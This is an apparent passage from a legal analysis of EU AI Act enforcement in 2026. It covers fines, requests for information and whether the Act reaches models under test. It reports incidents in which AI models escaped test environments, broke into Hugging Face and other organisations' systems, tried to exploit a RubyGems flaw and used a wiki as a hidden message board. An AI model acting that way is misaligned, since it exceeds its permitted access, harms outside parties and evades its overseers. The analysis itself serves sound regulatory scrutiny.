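A provider has two months and ten days from notification of a fine to challenge it before the General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The fine remains in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. Article 101 gives the judges unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can replace the Commission's amount with their own.

Providers may be able to go to court earlier, to challenge a request for information. The steel company in *Mannesmannröhren-Werke* had the improper questions annulled this way, but it waited almost three years for the judgment. Only binding acts can be challenged, and the title "simple request" suggests that a request is not binding. If the requests of 24 August 2026 were in fact binding, a provider that received one on the day it was sent had until 3 November to challenge it. A provider that took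 the title literally may have missed that deadline, but it could still raise its right against self-incrimination as a defence to a fine.

A provider that proves a procedural breach may still have to pay the fine. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, the Court of Justice said that if the Commission relied on an incriminating document without disclosing it, the judges disregard that document and ask whether the remaining evidence is enough to prove the infringement. The Court would probably treat an improperly compelled admission the same way. If the AI Office had forced a provider to write that its testing was inadequate, the Court would disregard that statement, but the test logs, the minutes and the provider's Model Report would remain in evidence.

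## What has the AI Office done with disclosed information since August 2026?

Since August 2026, the AI Office has used what companies told it to decide whom to question and what to ask. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced any proceedings, preliminary findings or fines under the rules for model providers. According to a Bloomberg report relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January. Both companies have signed the whole Code, and both told the Commission about the incidents in question before they became public.

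| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI tells the AI Office, and then the public, that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 30 July | Anthropic announces that its models gained access to three outside organisations |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 11 September | Researchers reveal the RubyGems incident |
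| 18 September | Euractiv reports that the Commission has no formal report from OpenAI on RubyGems |
| 9 October | News agencies report that OpenAI and Anthropic have received requests |
| November | News emerges of further questions to both companies |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations |

### The first formal requests

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August, while other accounts give only late August. The news came out on 26 August, when Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers "this week".

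*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests. Euractiv gave the same number, but only for the questions on copyright. The two accounts are consistent if every company got a common set of questions that included those on copyright, and only some got more. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions on Article 55.

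On safety, Virkkunen said the AI Office wanted to know how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. A signatory should already have covered much of this in its Framework and Model Report, but a false answer to a formal request carries a clearer risk of a fine than a false statement in those documents.

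The AI Office sent its formal copyright requests to developers because they had not published the required summary of their training content or had not answered informal copyright questions.

Euractiv also reported that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too. Article 91 does not require a second request, but this practice would fit the competition-law meaning of the title "Simple request for information". A company that did not answer in August may therefore have faced less risk of a fine than the wording of the Act suggests.

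### When did OpenAI and Anthropic receive theirs?

Both companies had received a formal request by 9 October, but the sources disagree on whether it came in August or in October.

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic appear to date from October, as Bloomberg reports. Virkkunen said in August that some providers had avoided a formal request through close dialogue. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, likewise reported, citing the news service Agence Europe, that most requests went to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission said in September that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may have left them out of the first round.

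However, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). That description would be odd if the August recipients did not include OpenAI and Anthropic. *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported the same day that both had received requests. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) dated the requests too late, to 14 October, the day Virkkunen spoke about them at a summit in Dublin.

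Most of these accounts would be consistent if there were two rounds, with general questions in August and questions about the incidents in October, but the Commission has not confirmed this. The two companies' close dialogue with the AI Office delayed a formal request by about six weeks if they received nothing until October, but not at all if they were among the August recipients.

Virkkunen also named several Chinese companies as recipients of binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list of signatories, so the AI Office has sent such requests to both signatories and non-signatories.

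### OpenAI's notification of the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI notified the AI Office that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Euractiv described the notification as an incident report, which suggests that OpenAI submitted it under Article 55(1)(c).

A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission "bilaterally" before their incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). The official's account contradicts Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

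The AI Office began with talks. Two days before the Commission gained the power to take formal action, the same official said it would see whether it needed "to follow up more formally". By October, the Commission had sent OpenAI a formal request.

The notification came first, but it may not have caused what followed. OpenAI published an account of the intrusion in July, and others have since examined it at length, so the Commission would have had reason to ask questions even without the notification. A company takes a greater risk when it reports an incident the public would never have discovered, because its report may be the only reason officials start asking questions.

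### Anthropic's disclosure of access to three organisations

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Faisal, Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and told the organisations on 27 July. Fortune (2026) noted that the EU was expanding its AI Office at the time of the announcement.

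The official quoted by Reuters did not say whether Anthropic had filed a serious incident report with the Commission under Article 55(1)(c) or had simply briefed officials. Only a formal report commits a signatory to the Code's follow-up reports. The Code's statement that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing refers to "reporting of a serious incident", so a company that only gave a briefing might not be able to rely on it.

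The AI Office then took the same steps with Anthropic as with OpenAI, moving from talks to a formal request. Anthropic had searched its own records and disclosed what it found, but the AI Office has not visibly treated it more leniently as a result. The Commission could still count the disclosure in Anthropic's favour when setting a fine.

### The RubyGems incident

On 11 September, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, and had, among other things, tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious claim. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a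 formal incident report.

OpenAI had to report the incident only if it was serious, although Euractiv's headline presents the case as a failure to report under EU rules. If the agents only retrieved public information, no report was due. If they tried to exploit a flaw and failed, the incident may have been a near miss, which under the Code can require an update to the Model Report instead. The public would not see such an update, so the lack of an incident report does not prove that OpenAI had told the AI Office nothing.

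The Commission may nevertheless find it easier to impose a fine over the RubyGems incident than over the other two. The intrusions at Hugging Face and the three organisations happened, and the companies disclosed them, before the Commission could impose fines. If OpenAI owed a report on RubyGems, it still owed one in September, when the Commission had that power.

The AI Office can also compare the incident reports it holds with what researchers, customers and employees reveal, and ask companies about anything missing from their reports. The scientific panel warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny.

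### A report OpenAI may not have owed

In another episode, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board, which OpenAI publicly confirmed on 5 September. Cornelißen and Hennis (2026) write in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission confirmed two days later that it had received an incident report about the wiki. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Cornelißen and Hennis's account is better supported because it gives a date and a named spokesman, Thomas Regnier.

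Hennis argues that the episode hardly fits the legal definition of a serious incident, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working and no serious damage to property is known. He suggests that the Code's assurance about admissions made it easier for OpenAI to report anyway. This is plausible, but Hennis offers no evidence of the company's reasons. Euractiv, by contrast, suggested based on OpenAI's conduct that the company reads its duty to report fairly narrowly. If OpenAI did report the wiki but not RubyGems, neither explanation fits both cases well.

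Regnier's comments are a rare indication of how officials treat such a report. He said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. The AI Office was therefore assessing the report's contents.

He declined to say when the report had arrived, although the legal test is whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". Hennis notes that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before the company said anything publicly. To allege that the report was late, the Commission would need to know both when OpenAI learned of the episode and when the report arrived.

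Hennis also points out that the Code lists monitoring public forums and software repositories among the ways a signatory may track its models after release. The AI Office could ask OpenAI whether it did this, and why outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, revealed what its agents had done at RubyGems.

### Did voluntary documents lead to the formal requests?

The clearest public evidence that disclosed documents led to a formal step is a single news story. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin repeated the claim for The Next Web but noted that the outlet had not verified it.

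If the story is right, officials found gaps in what the companies had given them and turned to a power backed by fines, so volunteering documents did not keep the matter informal.

The accounts do not identify the documents. Constantin wrote that the companies had "handed over" documents, which could mean Model Reports, incident reports or material from informal talks. Faisal wrote that they had "published" them, which would mean blog posts and technical reports. If Faisal is right, the episode reveals little about the Code, because a company's public statements can prompt questions whether or not it has signed the Code.

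The word "insufficient" also suggests that the AI Office was dissatisfied with what the documents left out. Asking a company to fill a gap is different from using its admission against it. A request for information does not open proceedings, prove an infringement or set a fine, so the story is not an example of enforcement use. If the Commission cited one of these documents in preliminary findings, that would be the first clear example.

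It is also impossible to tell whether fuller documents would have answered the AI Office's questions, making a formal request unnecessary, or given officials more reasons to send one.

### Does the AI Act cover models under internal testing?

The models at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market. If this exemption covers the incidents, the companies had no Article 55 duties regarding them, so the Commission could not use even a very frank report to prove a breach of that article.

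#### The argument against

Barry Scannell, a partner at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, its drafters never foresaw agents escaping during tests, and it would be a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped.

The Act's definitions support him on this last point. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a model's escape does not count as supplying it.

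#### The Commission's argument

An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews noted that Hugging Face operates worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU.

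The comparison explains why the Commission would want this power, but it does not provide a legal basis for it in the Act. The exemption in Article 2(8) depends on what the company was doing and whether the model was already on the market, and it does not mention effects. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape fits that category poorly because the Act defines it as testing an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data.

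The Commission has better arguments in the text of the Act. Under Article 55(1)(b), the systemic risks that providers must assess and reduce include those arising from a model's development, and not only those arising from its release or use. The recital on serious incidents also mentions development. Scannell could answer that these duties begin only once a model is on the market, so they do not cover a model the company has never released.

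That answer may not help a company testing a new version from the same training run as an existing model, because legally that version may already be on the market. Faisal lists the models in Anthropic's three cases as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model. If Anthropic already offered the first two in the EU when it tested them, it would struggle to claim the exemption for those tests. According to Cornelißen, the Commission declined to say which versions are available in the EU.

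#### A position in between

In the legal publication Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch agree with the Commission that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but argue that future incidents may not be.

Their caution is justified. The hardest incident to bring under the Act would be the escape of a model from a new training run, with no version on the market. It could also be the company's most capable model, and the one whose escape would worry the AI Office most.

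The Commission may focus on the company's preparations to avoid having to argue that an escape puts a model on the market. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to the model.

#### Does reporting an incident settle the question?

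A company does not bring itself under the Act by reporting an incident during testing, because the Act's scope depends on its text and a cautious company may report just in case. But a company that reported under Article 55(1)(c) and later argued that the article did not apply would have to explain why it had reported. The Code's statement on admissions does not address this, because it covers only wrongdoing.

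Neither company seems to have relied on the exemption to refuse to answer altogether. On 4 December, Bloomberg quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that officials were assessing replies from both.

### Further questions in the autumn

In November, the news site Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised the questions, which covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

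Bloomberg described similar questions as part of the October requests, so this may not have been a separate round.

The question about the number of incidents could reveal the most. The law only requires a company to report serious incidents, but if the AI Office formally asks for all incidents, the company has to include minor ones too. Whether an incident such as RubyGems had to be on the list would depend on the wording of the request.

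The question about changed practices is more delicate. A company will want to describe its improvements, because they suggest it takes the problem seriously and may shorten the duration of any infringement. But if it writes that it began monitoring a type of test in September, it also reveals that it was not doing so in July. The company cannot easily withhold this information on grounds of self-incrimination, because what it changed and when are questions of fact.

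### Calls for stricter enforcement

Some critics think the AI Office should already have done more than ask questions. An open letter to the European Council called for full enforcement of the AI Act and the Code. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent the letter with two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and researchers including Stuart Russell.

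The letter asks the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluating models to removing them from the market and imposing fines. The Commission prefers to proceed in stages, so the disagreement is mainly about how far and how fast the Commission should go. The letter also seems to call for the Commission to enforce the Code directly, which it cannot do.

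The letter's signatories also object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to develop the capacity to check these declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in evaluations. Such checks would make false statements riskier and accurate ones more credible. The Commission would also depend less on companies' statements as evidence, which would weaken one of the main objections to a use restriction.

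The EU already has some capacity to test models. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and neither body has described these tests as formal evaluations under Article 92.

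Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called the existing safeguards "entirely inadequate" in an interview with Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Soares also reported that legal experts were questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. Stricter enforcement would not resolve that doubt, because the Commission cannot fine a company for conduct the AI Act does not cover.

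The Commission has at least changed its tone. On 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could have models recalled in extreme cases. In October, Virkkunen suggested that companies' warnings about their own technology might be marketing, but said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

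### If the Commission opens proceedings

The investigations Bloomberg described concern only OpenAI and Anthropic, although other companies have had similar incidents. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, as Soares reported, and Borak mentioned a hacking incident involving Meta's models. Google has signed the Code and Meta has not, so the choice of companies does not show that signing protects a provider or makes it a target.

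Any case about the summer's incidents would face two difficulties. The Commission would have to show that the Act applied to the models being tested. It would probably also have to find a failure that continued after 2 August, such as weak safeguards that a company had still not fixed.

The Commission could open a case without revealing how it had used the companies' disclosures. OpenAI and Anthropic would learn only from preliminary findings whether it was relying on their July disclosures, their replies to the formal requests or evidence from other sources.
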